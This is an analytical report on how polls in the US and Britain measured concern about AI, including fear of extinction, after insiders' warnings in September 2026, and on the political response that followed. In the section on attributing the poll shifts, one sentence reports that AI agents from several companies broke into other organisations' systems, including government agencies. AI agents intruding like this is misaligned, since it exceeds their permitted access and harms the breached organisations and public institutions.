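| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |
| September 2026 | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives |

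Concern fell by ten points in the twenty months after the pause letter, which is too much to put down to chance in samples of more than a thousand. It had returned almost to its first level by June 2025, long before Coxon resigned. With liberals at 61 percent and conservatives at 44, concern in the whole country was almost certainly higher in September 2026 than in June 2025. But fifteen months separate those polls, and the series cannot show how much of the rise came after 8 September. (In early 2026 YouGov found 41 percent concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but a question about any technology does not belong in the series.)

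The longest poll series on AI in general comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 percent in November 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022. It rose to 52 percent by August 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since, including in June 2026. Nearly all of the rise therefore came in the eight months after December 2022, when ChatGPT was only weeks old. The pause letter and the extinction statement came out during those months, but people were also trying chatbots for themselves and reading about cheating, jobs and deepfakes.

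Pew's figures stayed flat, but answers to other poll questions changed somewhat. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then became less favorable in 2026, especially among young adults. This roughly matches the fall and rise in YouGov's figures.

Two polls taken soon after the warnings repeated questions asked earlier in the year. In March 2026, 55 percent of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53 percent. The share telling Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September. If the August sample was about the same size as September's, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points.

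On this evidence, the warnings had little effect on people's general opinion of AI. They may have had more effect on fear of extinction, as the headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment did, but nobody seems to have asked the same question about extinction in both August and late September.

### Why the warnings cannot take all the credit

Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to Coxon and Hubinger. The Hugging Face hack had happened two months earlier, and agents from several companies had broken into the systems of other organisations, including government agencies. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news of the chief executives' calls for a slowdown, so respondents were reacting to those calls as well as to the resignation. Data centres had become an issue in the election campaign. On 28 September, the last day of the AP-NORC interviews, news outlets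 reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of its next model over safety concerns.

Most Americans already wanted AI to slow down before the September warnings. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that in 2023, 72 percent of voters wanted a slowdown and 82 percent did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. In June 2026, 71 percent told YouGov that development was moving too fast, Dataconomy reported. AP-NORC's figure in late September was lower, at 64 percent, but the two polls' questions differed, so the gap does not show that the warnings reassured people. For the same reason, comparing the other two mismatched questions does not show a rise.

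A better test would have been possible with some luck. A pollster already interviewing people on 8 September could have compared answers from the days before the posts with answers from just after them. Researchers could also have re-interviewed people from an August survey. Either comparison would have excluded the effects of most of the summer's events, though not of Amodei's essay, which came too soon after the posts.

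### Liberals and conservatives move apart

In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were worried that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61 percent among liberals and fallen slightly to 44 percent among conservatives.

The partisan divergence had begun before the warnings. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll in which 63 percent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI. The increase over two years was seven points among all voters and 13 points among liberals. AP-NORC found that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

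President Trump's support for rapid AI development is one likely reason, since voters often follow their party's leaders on subjects they know little about. But conservatives did not become less worried, so if Trump influenced them, he kept their concern from rising as other people's did. Experience with AI may be another reason. In March 2026, 28 percent of very conservative Americans and 18 percent of very liberal ones told YouGov (2026) that they used AI regularly. But in April 2023, frequent users were much more worried about extinction than people who never used AI, so using it does not always reassure people.

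Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, called the relative lack of polarization on AI striking when Americans disagree so sharply on almost everything else. He was comparing AI with issues such as immigration and inflation, and by that standard he is right. Majorities of both parties think AI is moving too fast. In Politico's poll, 17 percent of Trump voters and 17 percent of his opponent's voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

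The trend matters more than the present gap between the parties, since they were once close on global warming too. Neither party has yet made AI safety its own issue. AP-NORC found that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*).

### Did people change what they do?

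In the week of the warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry in Britain too. In an Opinium poll later that month, almost one in four Britons said the warnings had led them to use AI less or stop using it, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was about a third. The great majority of them had cut down rather than stopped.

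Opinium's result seems to be a rare case of people acting on a warning about extinction, though in October YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons still used AI every week and that their concerns did not appear to be stopping regular use. The two results are compatible, because someone who now opens a chatbot three times a week instead of ten is still a weekly user. The October figure is also self-reported. Companies' records of how much Britons used their products in August and October would show whether use fell. These records would have to cover Britain separately, because growth elsewhere could hide a British fall in worldwide totals.

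A King's College London report published in July found that 42 percent of Britons were deliberately limiting their use of AI, according to To Thema Online's *4 στους 10 γυρίζουν την πλάτη στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. The most common reason, given by 29 percent, was privacy and security, while 22 percent preferred to keep working as they always had. People's accounts of their own motives are unreliable, so when Opinium asked about the warnings two months later, some of these people may have cited the warnings as a reason for something they were already doing.

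Using a chatbot less, which a person can do alone, would also do almost nothing to prevent the harm Hubinger described. Opinium's respondents gave more relevant answers about policy. Sixty-nine percent wanted more regulation, 37 percent wanted companies to pause development of the most powerful systems until safeguards were stronger, and another 18 percent wanted them to stop altogether.

### Worry without priority

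Before the warnings, Americans who feared extinction from AI gave the subject little political weight. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI would likely cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

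About 2 percent of all voters thought extinction likely and named AI among their top two issues, while a quarter thought extinction likely and did not name AI. So roughly 7 percent of the people who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5 percent of everyone else. Allowing for rounding, voters who believed that AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than others to treat it as a priority.

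Jain's headline suggests that these voters don't care, but they may instead have answered "likely" without much thought. They may also think the danger is decades away, since the question gave no date, or that no candidate would do anything about it. In the AP-NORC poll, a Minnesota truck driver who was worried about losing his job to AI recalled the *Terminator* films and said he could do nothing to control it.

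AI mattered in the midterm elections of 3 November mostly through data centres. About 60 percent of voters supported limits on new ones, with little difference between the parties, according to an Associated Press poll quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. They worried about water supplies and electricity prices. Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) that voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local measures on the ballot. These votes are weak evidence of what voters think about the risk of extinction.

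No national poll from November or December appears to have repeated September's questions about survival or asked voters again to rank AI against other issues, so it is unclear whether the concern lasted. After *The Day After*, nuclear war became more salient for only a few weeks, but the film aired on a single evening, whereas news about AI has continued.

### Insiders, executives and the charge of marketing

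Coxon expected people to suspect his motives, and wrote in his resignation posts, "This is not a marketing stunt." Critics have long said that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, raise their valuations and invite rules that would favour the companies already in the lead. They could point to the timing, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, Nolan reported, and OpenAI was planning to follow. The Townhall columnist suspected Musk of wanting regulation to hold back competitors.

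This is a weak explanation of Coxon's behaviour. He gave up his job and accused both companies of irresponsibility just before they hoped to attract investors. Hubinger told those investors that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one, which would be an unusual statement in an advertisement.

The charge is more plausible against the executives, because anyone who says a product might become powerful enough to end humanity is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful. But if the talk of danger were mainly for show, executives should sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon wrote that executives tone down their language for the press, and Marks wrote that concern tends to increase with seniority. VandeHei and Allen, who had been talking to dozens of people at the companies for months, also found those people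 increasingly alarmed. All of this testimony comes from insiders or people close to them. The 2022 AI Impacts survey is more independent, since it covered machine-learning researchers in general, and their typical estimates were not far from Hubinger's.

Actions that cost money are also better evidence than essays. OpenAI cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model and postponed its share sale, but it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, only weeks after the planned date. VandeHei and Allen described the companies as going "full speed ahead" while practically begging for regulation. According to Marks, the companies attribute this to commercial incentives and to the belief that less responsible rivals would build the technology anyway, which someone can sincerely hold while also profiting from it.

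None of this shows that the researchers are right, since sincere people can be wrong. People who fear AI are probably more likely to join a company that presents itself as careful, where they work with others who share the fear. Insiders have seen models that the public has not, but like the atomic scientists, they know more about the technology than about the harm it will do. VandeHei and Allen conceded that outsiders could not check such vague warnings, but still thought it reckless to ignore them.

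The public distrusts AI companies but still takes the danger seriously. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 percent had a lot. Since 73 percent were concerned about human survival, at least 47 percent were both concerned and distrustful. In Britain, about three in five people had an unfavourable view of AI companies, according to *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026). People who used AI every day were the only group with a favourable view on balance.

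This kind of distrust may even make a warning more believable, as when a tobacco company admits that cigarettes kill. It is likely to reduce support for the companies' proposed remedies more than belief in their warnings. Believing Amodei about the danger gives people no obvious reason to trust his view of who should manage it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, most respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

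### The political response

Politicians from both parties reacted to Coxon's posts within days. The Republican congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session of Congress on AI, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, declared an emergency. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that month to ban the development of superintelligence. On 15 September Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, headlined the same forum in Washington, and Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing.

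The House of Representatives was in recess until November, and Pointer reported in October that none of the proposed bills was likely to advance soon. Trump rejected the idea of a ban and dismissed the alarm as a "hoax", according to Townhall.

The administration preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI) and promised internal and external reviews. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported in early December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These steps could make the companies more careful, but they do not require the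 slowdown that Amodei and the July petition had asked for. They also fall short of the mandatory standards that most poll respondents wanted.

Trump's main argument against a slowdown is that China would gain from it. On the day Coxon resigned, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters". China would have time to catch up if the United States stopped alone. But Bessent's argument assumes that whichever country builds superintelligence first will be able to control it. If Hubinger is right that nobody yet knows how to do that, winning the race could be as dangerous as losing it.

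Americans seem less convinced than their government of the need to win the AI race. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23 percent chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. In a Fox News poll in December 2025, eight in ten voters gave a similar answer when the alternative was moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Hardly anyone wants to speak against safety, so support for accepting a Chinese lead is probably lower than these two polls suggest. When AP-NORC asked about each goal separately, about 80 percent thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

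A slowdown that both countries could verify would avoid the difficulty, but it would need the kind of agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union failed to reach over the bomb. The United States and China have taken small steps towards one. In September they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

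Britain has moved in the same direction. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations in September that cooperation on AI would be central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. In a speech on 30 November, which his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, he asked other countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks during the presidency. By Coxon's account, the people building AI think that would leave about three years.
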